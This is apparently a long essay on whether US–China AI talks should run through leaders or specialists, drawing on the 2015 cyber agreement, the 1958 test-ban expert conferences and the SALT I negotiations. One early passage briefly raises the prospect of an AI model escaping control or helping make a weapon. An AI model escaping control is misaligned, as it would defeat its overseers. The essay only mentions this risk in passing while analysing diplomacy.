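### What leaders learn by meeting

There is also a psychological argument for summits, which the political scientist Marcus Holmes made in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018). Rivals can never be certain of each other's intentions, and a written assurance is easy to fake. Holmes argued that people in the same room pick up intentions from facial expressions, tone and timing, partly because the brain simulates the behaviour it observes. These signals are hard to control for hours at a time. In his account, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came to trust each other's intentions through their meetings, even though they left Reykjavik in 1986 without an agreement.

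Leaders have also misjudged each other in person. After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he had the impression of a man who would keep his word. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of many experiments and found that people told lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Those experiments mostly involved strangers with little at stake, so they may understate what leaders learn over several meetings. But neuroscientists dispute how much the brain's mirroring of other people's actions explains our understanding of their intentions. Trump and Xi also speak through interpreters.

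An accurate reading of Xi might help Trump judge whether China plans to use AI in a surprise attack. But he would learn little from it about whether a Chinese company's model could escape control or help a criminal make a weapon, because Xi may not know himself. Gewirtz doubted that two leaders could discuss AI in much detail and imagined them agreeing that it matters and leaving the rest to others. For accidents and misuse, a leader's impression is less useful than Sheehan's test from the previous section, in which specialists judge whether their counterparts have really worked on a problem.

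### Who can decide in China

The argument for leaders is stronger for China than for most countries, because so much authority rests with Xi. Chinese officials also describe the system this way. In July, when journalists asked about possible AI talks, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that diplomacy between heads of state plays an "irreplaceable strategic guiding role", according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). He said China was willing to implement the consensus that the leaders had reached. Usually, the leaders agree on a general direction and officials then work within it.

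Without Xi's approval, an official can explain existing Chinese rules, ask questions and repeat positions the leadership has adopted, but can hardly offer anything new. For some time, the leadership had adopted very few positions on AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, Sheehan said that in September 2025 he asked people involved in Chinese policy how the government viewed AI safety. They told him it was on the agenda but the government had not yet made up its mind. After Mythos appeared, he heard from people in contact with different parts of the bureaucracy that some officials thought they had the problem under control, while others were worried and wanted to talk. A delegation from a bureaucracy this divided would tend to keep to general statements until someone senior settled the matter.

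Still, some technical work in China has gone ahead without a settled position from the country's leaders. Sheehan pointed to a new working group on technical standards for AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab. According to the July report in Quartz, China was the side that wanted technical talks rather than political ones. Beijing may have seen them as useful, or as a way to avoid commitments.

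A delegation led by a senior party figure could do more than one led by a vice minister, who speaks for only one ministry. A member of the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, outranks ordinary ministers and can get several of them to accept a common position. He also has better access to Xi, so he can get an answer during the negotiation. China sent such an envoy to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, attended as Xi's special representative, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*.

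The choice of envoy also affects what the talks cover. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan considered Vice Premier He Lifeng the logical counterpart for Bessent. He Lifeng is a Politburo member who oversees economic relations with the United States, and Xinhua reported that he led the Chinese delegation in New York in September. With him in charge, AI is discussed alongside tariffs and minerals.

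Ding Xuexiang would bring a different portfolio. He ranks sixth in the Politburo Standing Committee and directs the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, according to The Wire China. In October he discussed AI governance with foreign executives and academics, including Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Ding could probably speak for more of the officials who work on AI. But neither man could accept a limit on Chinese AI without Xi's approval, and both would need specialists with them to discuss testing.

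Concentrated authority has a drawback for Beijing. Putnam observed that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that domestic pressure prevents them from accepting a deal. If a Chinese negotiator says that the security ministry will not allow something, the American negotiator can suggest asking Xi to overrule the ministry.

### The cyber agreement of September 2015

The closest precedent for a US–China promise about digital technology is the agreement between Obama and Xi on commercial hacking. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of such theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi at their summit that June. Before they met, Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, which weakened Obama's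 position, and Xi made no promise there to stop the hacking.

Over the next two years the United States put more pressure on China to agree. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the security company that had bought Mandiant, lists the main steps. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks. By late summer, newspapers were reporting that his administration had begun to prepare sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

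In early September Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of the police and the courts, to Washington as Xi's special envoy. He brought a large delegation and spent several days negotiating with American security officials. After Meng left, and about a week before Xi arrived, Obama said publicly that he was preparing measures that would put significant strain on the relationship if the two countries did not resolve the issue. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced an agreement that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies, which both countries meant to continue. It also depended on a government's knowledge and intent, which outsiders can rarely prove. Kimmel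 notes that neither country trusts the other to judge intent.

The leaders left the follow-up to ministers, who were to meet twice a year to review requests for help with investigations. Their second meeting took place in June 2016. China sent senior officials even though the US homeland security secretary had pulled out after a mass shooting in Orlando, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried.

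That month FireEye reported that it had counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations, by 72 groups it believed to be Chinese. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

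FireEye did not attribute most of the decline in hacking to the agreement. The decline began in mid-2014, at about the time of the first criminal charges and more than a year before the two presidents made their promise. Activity dropped further shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. Xi also had his own reasons to reduce the hacking, because he was bringing the army's hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. In Putnam's terms, the promise was probably already within China's win-set, because it suited a policy Xi was pursuing at home. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought several causes had contributed, including the threat of sanctions.

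The figures have weaknesses. The blog emptywheel objected that FireEye had not shown where the decline took place. It added that the most recent numbers might rise, since companies often call in investigators months or years after a break-in. The count would also fall if hackers became more cautious, even if they stole no less. But FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall, because it earned money by responding to attacks. That August it cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its jobs had become smaller and shorter, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

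The hacking also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three groups broke into the networks of four semiconductor industry firms in April and May 2016. FireEye did not see them take data from those firms, and it often could not tell whether a group wanted military or commercial information. An Obama administration official told Reuters that the government was not ready to say that China was fully complying.

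FireEye also doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups to the same degree. The groups included contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals as well as soldiers. Some of the later break-ins may therefore have been what Putnam called involuntary defection, which even Xi could not entirely prevent. A promise about AI would face the same problem if it depended on what private companies did.

The promise lost its force within a few years. The ministerial talks lapsed during Trump's first term. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign of theft from companies and linked them to the Ministry of State Security. American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise. Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable". A more generous reading is that it worked while the threat of sanctions was recent and the ministers kept meeting, and failed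 when the trade war gave Beijing less reason to keep it. Both readings fit the decline in 2016 and the charges in 2018, and the public data on break-ins are not enough to show which is right.

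## Whether technical questions can be separated from political ones: the expert conferences of 1958

People who propose leaving AI talks to specialists assume that the specialists can settle the technical questions on their own and leave the political ones to their governments. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this with nuclear tests in 1958. Their scientists met in Geneva that summer to work out whether anyone could police a test ban, and after seven weeks they agreed on a report. Within five months the American government had decided that part of the report was wrong, but by then it was negotiating a treaty based on the report.

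Fallout had made nuclear testing a political problem. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether to follow. The State Department was interested in a ban, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, thought a ban would endanger American security. A conference of experts allowed Eisenhower to respond to the Soviet announcement before he had settled the argument.

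The delegations argued about politics before they got to the science. The Soviet scientists wanted a commitment in advance that the conference's purpose was a test ban. The Western scientists insisted on an agenda limited to detection, and after two days they got it. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the standard history of the negotiations, found that the American scientists had almost no political instructions. Nobody had told them how much risk of undetected cheating the United States would accept. The Soviet delegation included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

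### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Tests in the air were easier to detect because they produce a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris. The scientists expected to identify such explosions as small as one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. A deep underground test can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too.

The best way to tell explosions from earthquakes was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations record a push while others record a pull. But a weak first movement can disappear in the ground's background vibration. An analyst who misses it may read the swing back as the first movement and mistake an explosion for an earthquake. Small earthquakes are also far more common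 than large ones, so a network meant to detect smaller tests has to deal with many more suspicious events.

The delegations began with very different networks and settled on a third. The figures for the Soviet proposal are Western estimates.

| Network | Control posts | Ability to identify underground events |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | 5% of explosions at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5, 90% at 20 |
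| First Western design | About 650 | 90% of explosions at 1 kiloton |
| Agreed network | 160–170 on land, about 10 ships | About 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons, few at 1 |

The scientists could not determine from seismology how small a test the network ought to detect, because that depended on what a country could gain from a secret test of 1 or 5 kilotons and on how many foreign posts Moscow would accept. During a six-day break in the formal meetings, James Fisk, who led the American delegation, tried to find out whether Washington considered the 5-kiloton network an acceptable risk, but he could not get an answer. He had also suggested a report that set out all three networks with their limitations, which would have left the choice to governments. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only a report with a single network, and on 11 August the two delegations agreed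 on one. According to Jacobson and Stein, many of the Western scientists had not realised at first that diplomats would negotiate from their figures.

The experts refused to discuss some questions on the grounds that they were political. Fedorov wanted the report to recommend that only one or two people from the other side work at each post. The final text specified a staff of about 30 but not their nationalities. It also stated that an international body "can send an inspection group" to the site of a suspicious event, but did not specify how often or what would happen if the host country objected.

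Still, the scientists changed each other's minds. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes a dispute over how far away a listening post could hear an explosion. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements and showed that the Soviet ranges were much too long. The Soviet delegation accepted their conclusions with minor changes. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a system it could evade, but Soviet delegates pressed for one that could catch very small tests. Every Western participant Scoville asked had changed his mind. Sheehan hopes specialists can make this kind of judgement about Chinese officials. Scoville also predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a ban before it risked being caught cheating, and in September 1961 it openly ended an informal moratorium.

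### The Hardtack data and the big hole

On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report" (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He also offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks began, if the Soviet Union did not resume its own. The talks were due to open on 31 October, and all three nuclear powers hurried to finish their tests. The American series, Hardtack II, included two underground explosions, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), that were big enough to provide useful seismic data.

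Until then the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. The new data suggested that the experts had overestimated Rainier's signal, partly because their calculation had ignored three nearby stations that recorded nothing. Analysts lowered the test's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also found that the first movement had to be three times as strong as the background vibration to be reliable. The experts had assumed that twice as strong was enough.

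A panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner estimated how many earthquakes on land the network would fail to tell from explosions each year.

| Estimate | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | – | – |
| Same network, new data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same posts, better equipment and methods | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The network would perform roughly as well at 20 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at 5. The improved version would have 100 seismometers at each post, up from 10, and would use other signs besides the first movement.

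The evidence for the revision was weak. It came from three explosions, all in the same volcanic rock, and the scientists who first briefed the negotiators on the revision thought the change was within experimental error. The President's Science Advisory Committee endorsed it, though some members later felt they had been hasty. Further tests led the United States to revise its figures again, and Burr and Montford call the pessimistic conclusion of 1958 wrong.

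Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, opposed a ban mainly because he distrusted the Soviet Union and thought that further development of nuclear weapons would benefit the West. After the Geneva conference, he asked scientists to look for ways to hide a test from the detection network. Most of their ideas were impractical, but Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, calculated that a large enough underground cavity would muffle an explosion. The pressure on the walls of such a cavity is too low to crush the rock, so the rock springs back and sends out a much weaker wave.

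Latter estimated that the signal could shrink by a factor of 300, which would make a 10-kiloton test look like one of about 33 tons. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, had told the Geneva conference that muffling would not work, but he accepted the new theory and put the factor at 700. The remaining doubt was about engineering, since the hole for a 10-kiloton test would have to be 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground.

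The government kept the theory secret until December 1959, partly to avoid teaching Moscow how to cheat. The Berkner panel's published findings, released in June 1959, mentioned only a factor of "ten or more", which Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. Opponents of the treaty therefore had to argue in public from the earthquake figures, although the cavity worried them more, and supporters could not answer that greater concern.

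### How the report bound Washington

Officials met on 30 December 1958 to decide what to do about the new data. Science advisers gave them a paper with several options, including a ban on atmospheric tests alone, better equipment, more inspections, and permission for small underground tests. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight the system had to be. He could not get an answer from the paper, because whether occasional inspections would deter cheating was a judgement "which cannot be made on technical grounds alone", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

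The Americans presented the data in Geneva on 5 January 1959. Tsarapkin, now the Soviet negotiator, reacted angrily, and for months the Soviet government refused to let a technical group examine the data. Its delegation treated the experts' report as final.

The report was not a treaty, so the United States could have disowned it. But the Americans had proposed the conference, their scientists had agreed to the findings and their president had praised them in public. Later that month John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told advisers that abandoning the report would leave the country "in a very bad posture". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* records that one of his officials, Philip Farley, said the report's estimate of how many earthquakes would look suspicious had been accurate on the information then available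 but was not binding. The binding part, he said, was the principle that inspectors must check whatever the instruments could not explain, which nobody had challenged.

Farley's distinction was logical, but it understated how much the bargain had changed. Soviet scientists had accepted inspection when they expected 20 to 100 unexplained events a year around the world. With 1,500 such events, the same principle could bring far more foreigners into the Soviet Union. The experts of 1958 had expected detection to improve and had not planned for it to get worse. A US–Chinese finding about how to test AI models could face the same problem if a later discovery made the agreed test less reliable, because the government that announced the discovery would seem to be trying to escape its commitments. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance how to revise a finding.

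### The Surprise Attack Conference

American military leaders were already unhappy about what the first conference had led to. In September 1958, *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958) told the president's science adviser of officers' private view that a "technical success" at Geneva, together with world opinion and Soviet propaganda, had forced the United States to stop testing before any inspection system existed. To prevent this from happening again, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, insisted that the next expert conference, on guarding against surprise attack, discuss inspection but not limits on forces.

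In August, a working group of officials, scientists and military officers had warned that observation alone could not greatly reduce the threat of a massive attack, and that talks confined to inspection were unlikely to deal with it. The delegation nevertheless went to Geneva with narrow instructions.

The conference opened on 10 November with experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. The Western delegations had prepared papers on the techniques of inspection. The chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, was a deputy foreign minister, and his government considered discussing inspection useless without steps towards disarmament, according to a Soviet broadcast transcribed by the CIA. The two sides never agreed on an agenda. When they adjourned on 18 December without setting a date for another meeting, Kuznetsov accused the West of using the talks to prepare a surprise attack, as the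 N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported. The American and Chinese delegations that discussed AI in Geneva in 2024 were similarly mismatched.

By the end, the Western specialists agreed with part of the Soviet argument. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on the American delegation, told Eisenhower that inspection alone could be dangerous, because it would show the Soviet Union how American bombers and missiles were deployed and protected. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the scientists and the military men had come to think that inspection was worthwhile only if combined with limits on weapons. Their instructions had kept them from exploring this with the other side.

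A broader mandate might not have produced an agreement either. The Soviet delegates refused to discuss long-range missiles and proposed an inspection zone that extended only 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe. But William Foster, who led the American delegation, reported a consensus that resuming on the same narrow basis would be pointless.

### How many inspections

In the test-ban talks, the dispute over suspicious events became a negotiation over the number of inspections. Khrushchev told Harold Macmillan in early 1959 that there were some 2,000 earthquakes a year and that the Western plan would let inspectors visit the site of any of them, which he considered a licence to spy. Macmillan suggested a ceiling on inspections, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In a letter published by the State Department, he explained that he meant the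 ceiling to replace the veto Moscow wanted over each visit. The Soviet delegation then formally proposed a fixed annual number of inspections, and Eisenhower acknowledged the proposal in a letter to Khrushchev.

Khrushchev had some reason to be suspicious. The CIA favoured any measure that might make Soviet society more open, and Eisenhower also saw inspection as a way to get qualified observers into the country. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

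In the early 1960s the United States usually demanded 20 inspections a year, calculated as a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept about three. By March 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven. In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, Macmillan estimated that, with about 25 unidentified events a year, seven inspections would give nearly a one in four chance of catching a secret test, and three would give a one in nine chance.

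The chances improve if a government cheats more than once. If three of the 25 events were tests, seven inspections chosen at random would have about a 65 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, and three inspections would have about a 33 percent chance. But inspectors might stand directly above the site of a test and find nothing, because the debris could be hundreds of feet down. Swedish scientists thought an inspection was unlikely to recover any debris, and American scientists came to share their doubts.

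Even if Kennedy had known the exact chance of detection, he would still have had to judge whether it was high enough. That depended on how much Moscow feared exposure, how useful a small test was, and what would happen without a treaty. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States would be at greater risk without a ban than with one. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing whatever the chance of detection. Macmillan told Kennedy that laymen kept talking about the technical aspect while "the experts always tell us that it is a political problem".

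Macmillan had made the problem worse in Moscow in 1959, when he casually mentioned various annual totals of inspections, from twelve down to three, to illustrate an argument. Khrushchev afterwards treated the remark as a British proposal. Rusk, who later became Kennedy's secretary of state, warned in 1960 that leaders cannot try out ideas as safely as envoys can.

In April 1962 eight countries outside the two alliances tried to separate the verification of a nuclear test ban from politics. They proposed a commission of scientists that would work on a "purely scientific and nonpolitical basis". Countries under suspicion "could invite" the commission to visit. The United States wanted to know whether those countries would have to invite it. The eight declined to explain, partly because a clear answer would have broken up their own compromise, so the United States read the text as requiring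 inspections and the Soviet Union read it as making them voluntary.

### From Paris to Moscow

Agreement had seemed closer in the spring of 1960. The negotiators had largely accepted a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a temporary moratorium on those. Experts and diplomats had reduced a complicated subject to two questions that the leaders could decide at their planned meeting in Paris that May: how many inspections each country would accept and how long the moratorium would last.

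On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight, Khrushchev demanded an apology, and the summit collapsed without a decision on inspections. According to ChinaTalk, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues that Khrushchev would have continued to seek better relations if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted American spying. Nobody can know whether the leaders would otherwise have agreed on inspections. The Geneva talks continued after the summit failed, which gives some support to the claim that technical channels survive crises, but the talks did not resolve the dispute.

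The Atomic Energy Commission had proposed a way around the problem at the December 1958 meeting about the Hardtack data, which was to ban atmospheric tests first and leave underground tests for later. The United States raised versions of this idea in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. He changed his mind mostly for political reasons. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, he and Mao were quarrelling openly, and Kennedy had been writing to him privately and in June gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired.

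Kennedy and Macmillan sent the diplomat Averell Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham to Moscow. The talks began on 15 July, and ten days later the negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It requires no inspections. Each country could rely on its own instruments to detect tests in the air, and the experts' conclusion that such tests were detectable had held up throughout the dispute over earthquakes.

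The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. The science advisers had predicted in 1958 that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would probably have little long-run effect on weapons development.

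## How leaders and delegations divided the work in US–Soviet nuclear talks

The 1963 treaty restricted nuclear tests but not the weapons themselves. Over the next two decades the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit their missiles through summits, standing talks between delegations and a secret back channel. Four episodes between 1967 and 1986 give a fairly detailed record of what leaders settled, what specialists settled and where the handover between them went wrong.

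### Glassboro, 1967

Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. One of Johnson's main aims was to prevent an arms race in anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads.

His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought such systems would make both countries less safe, because a race to build them would lead to a race in offensive weapons. Each country was deterred from attacking because the other could still retaliate. If a surprise attack would leave the victim with only 100 missiles, and the attacker could shoot down 100, the attacker might hope to escape retaliation. The other country would therefore build more missiles to make sure some got through.

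McNamara explained this to Kosygin over lunch. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to Time, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave the standard answer that his country needed protection against American missiles. Kosygin's reply was angrier. ChinaTalk, drawing on the historian Hal Brands, quotes him as saying "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!"

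Johnson used the summit to ask for technical talks. According to the State Department record of the lunch on 25 June, he asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials, and complained that he had proposed such a meeting three months earlier. Kosygin objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences, and Johnson assured him that they would discuss offensive weapons too. Kosygin then said he was willing to return with a team of experts but saw little prospect of progress during the Vietnam war.

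Specialists would probably have done no better that summer, because Moscow did not yet accept that defences were a problem and was well behind in missiles. Gerard Smith, who later led the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), told the Boston broadcaster GBH that a country is unlikely to agree to limits when it is clearly behind. By 1969 the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

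In July 1968 Johnson announced that the two countries would start talks, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August ended that plan. When the talks finally opened in November 1969, Soviet delegates made McNamara's argument, saying they had once considered missile defences humane but had come to see them as destabilising. Smith was surprised by their bluntness and thought McNamara's talk at Glassboro might have influenced them. By then the Soviets also had a more practical reason for their position, because the United States was planning Safeguard, with up to 12 sites, while the Soviet Union had only a limited system around Moscow.

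### The SALT I delegations

The talks began in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, in sessions that usually lasted several months. Smith's delegation combined diplomats, military officers and scientists, many of whom had known each other for years. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, told Smith that he had not met any of his own colleagues until a few days before the talks.

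At a formal session, each delegation read out a paper, which took up to half an hour with translation. The delegates then split into smaller groups, generals with generals and diplomats with diplomats, and spent an hour or more discussing what the papers implied. Satellite photography helped a great deal because it let each country count the other's missile silos and submarines without sending inspectors.

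Smith had little freedom to bargain. He called the American negotiators "guided instruments", and poor guidance delayed them by months. In 1970 Washington offered the Soviet Union several options on missile defence, including one site around each capital. The Soviets, who were already defending Moscow, accepted that option. Washington then realised that it did not want to defend its politicians and leave everyone else exposed, so the delegation had to back away from the offer. Washington later told the delegates to propose four American sites for every Soviet one, then three, then two, although they had expected from the start to end up with equal numbers.

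Smith most regretted the failure to ban MIRVs, multiple warheads that a single missile can aim at separate targets. The United States had tested them by 1970, but the Soviet Union had not. The United States proposed a ban but demanded inspections that Moscow was certain to reject, and the Soviet counterproposal would have allowed testing. Smith's delegation suggested a compromise that banned both testing and production, but Washington never authorised it. Smith recalled that in 1971 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked Henry Kissinger whether an agreement had to cover MIRVs, and Kissinger indicated that it did not. Smith conceded that neither government seemed to want a ban, in which case changing the format of the talks would have made no difference.

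### What the back channel settled in May 1971

By the end of 1970 the delegations were deadlocked over what to negotiate first. Moscow formally proposed reaching an agreement on missile defence first and leaving offensive weapons until later. Richard Nixon and Kissinger wanted to negotiate both together. The Soviet Union was quickly adding missiles and the United States was not, so they regarded Safeguard, the US missile defence system, as their main leverage and did not want to give it up early. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, a study of Nixon's secret recordings, describes how Nixon and Kissinger bypassed their own government to break the deadlock.

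On 9 January 1971 Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new land-based missile launchers while the two countries negotiated a fuller agreement on offensive weapons. He left any special provision for submarines to "detailed negotiations", according to the State Department record. The leaders would approve the framework in an exchange of letters, and the delegations would then write the agreements. The Politburo accepted the principle in February and the basic terms in late April. Smith and the secretaries of state and defence knew nothing about the offer.

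In early May the secret and official talks overlapped when Semenov began describing to Smith a deal very close to Kissinger's offer. He talked about it for five hours on a boat trip, and Smith reported it to Washington as a new Soviet proposal. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, an alarmed Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May. He had to send Smith instructions for a reply but could not explain where the proposal had come from. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to offer anything and that the Soviet delegation did not know about the private talks. In Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon instead thought that Moscow had told Semenov about the back channel and that Semenov was trying to get better terms from Smith.

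Nixon cared most about reaching the two agreements at the same time. Kissinger asked Dobrynin to add the word "simultaneously" to the Soviet letter. Dobrynin answered that the letter already implied it and that going back to the Politburo would cause delay. Kissinger settled for putting the American understanding on record himself.

On 20 May Nixon announced that the two governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Within days, the Soviet delegation in Vienna was arguing that it would turn to offensive weapons only after the ABM agreement had been fully negotiated. Kissinger protested to Dobrynin and, to apply pressure, told the American ambassador in West Germany to drag out separate talks on Berlin.

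Despite this dispute, the announcement gave the delegations a clear goal, which they had lacked for over a year. They had to produce a permanent treaty on defences and an interim freeze on offensive launchers. They still had to work out which weapons the freeze would cover, when it would begin and how many defence sites each country could keep.

Kissinger told Smith about the deal over breakfast on 19 May. Smith's note, published by the State Department, records that he welcomed the result but found the drafting loose, little more than an agreement to agree. Kissinger promised to try to make one correction but said he had no flexibility for others. Smith said he could take no responsibility for the wording.

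The White House's interest in summits also affected smaller agreements. The delegations had been discussing measures against accidental war and improvements to the 1963 hotline. Moscow was willing to sign separate agreements on these, but Washington wanted to hold them for the final package. After the May announcement, Kissinger suggested signing the hotline agreement sooner and saving the one on accidents for a summit. But the two governments signed both in September 1971, eight months before Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met.

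### Submarines and heavy missiles

The questions Kissinger had left open in January 1971 came up again in the final weeks of the talks. Smith said Kissinger had told Dobrynin that the United States could accept an agreement with or without submarine-launched missiles, which gave Moscow little reason to make concessions on them. On 6 April 1972, according to another State Department note, Dobrynin reported that Moscow would find it very difficult to include submarines at all. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow that month. The final terms allowed the Soviet Union 62 modern submarines with 950 launchers and the United States 44 with 710.

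The two sides disputed the starting figure behind these totals. The Soviet Union could reach 950 missiles only by retiring one older launcher for each missile it added above the starting figure, so a higher starting figure meant fewer retirements. Moscow claimed to have 48 modern submarines in service or under construction. At 16 missiles each, they would carry 768, so Moscow would have to retire 182 older launchers to reach the ceiling. The Americans believed there were only 41 to 43 such submarines, with at most 688 missiles, which would require Moscow to retire at least 262.

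On 25 May, the day before the signing, Kissinger was still arguing about this in Moscow with Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet government. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* shows that they had nearly agreed on a starting figure of 740 but disagreed about which old submarines it included. Kissinger had none of Smith's delegation with him, and the only interpreters present were Soviet. They stopped at 6.35 p.m. to see *Swan Lake* and resumed at 11.30. By then they differed only over about 70 missiles on old diesel submarines. Kissinger proposed not counting these unless the Soviet Union replaced them with modern missiles, and the final protocol adopted his solution.

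The dispute over heavy missiles ended less satisfactorily. The United States was especially worried about the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, because of the weight of warheads it could carry. According to an account republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons stopped the Soviet Union from converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones. But the two delegations never agreed on what a heavy missile was, so the Americans issued their own definition, which did not bind Moscow. That definition, published by the State Department, covered any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service.

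Limiting the size of silos offered some protection against much larger missiles, which would need larger silos. On 22 May a small working group in Helsinki agreed that neither country would significantly enlarge its silos. Nixon was dissatisfied and raised the wording with Brezhnev, who by Kissinger's account called "significantly" meaningless and preferred a limit of 10 to 15 percent. Three days later Gromyko offered "substantially" as if it were a concession. Kissinger complained that they had wasted three hours with Brezhnev and two with Gromyko. The governments eventually kept the Helsinki wording and added a statement that "significantly" meant 10 to 15 percent.

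Even the percentage was ambiguous, because it applied to a silo's dimensions. A silo that is 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and one that is also 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The Soviet Union later put a new missile, the SS-19, into silos built for the much smaller SS-11. American critics considered this a violation, but Moscow had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile. The negotiators of the next treaty did not settle both questions until 1979. They limited any increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, and set the boundary between light and heavy missiles at the SS-19.

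### Smith's complaint and Kissinger's defence

Smith told Kissinger that having two channels was dangerous and demeaning to his delegation when the negotiators in one did not know what those in the other were doing. He also thought the back channel had achieved little, because the deal he heard about in May 1971 was the one the delegations had been discussing the previous October. But Moscow had formally proposed an agreement on defences alone in December 1970, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's view. When Semenov brought up the combined deal in May, he may well have been responding to Kissinger's offer.

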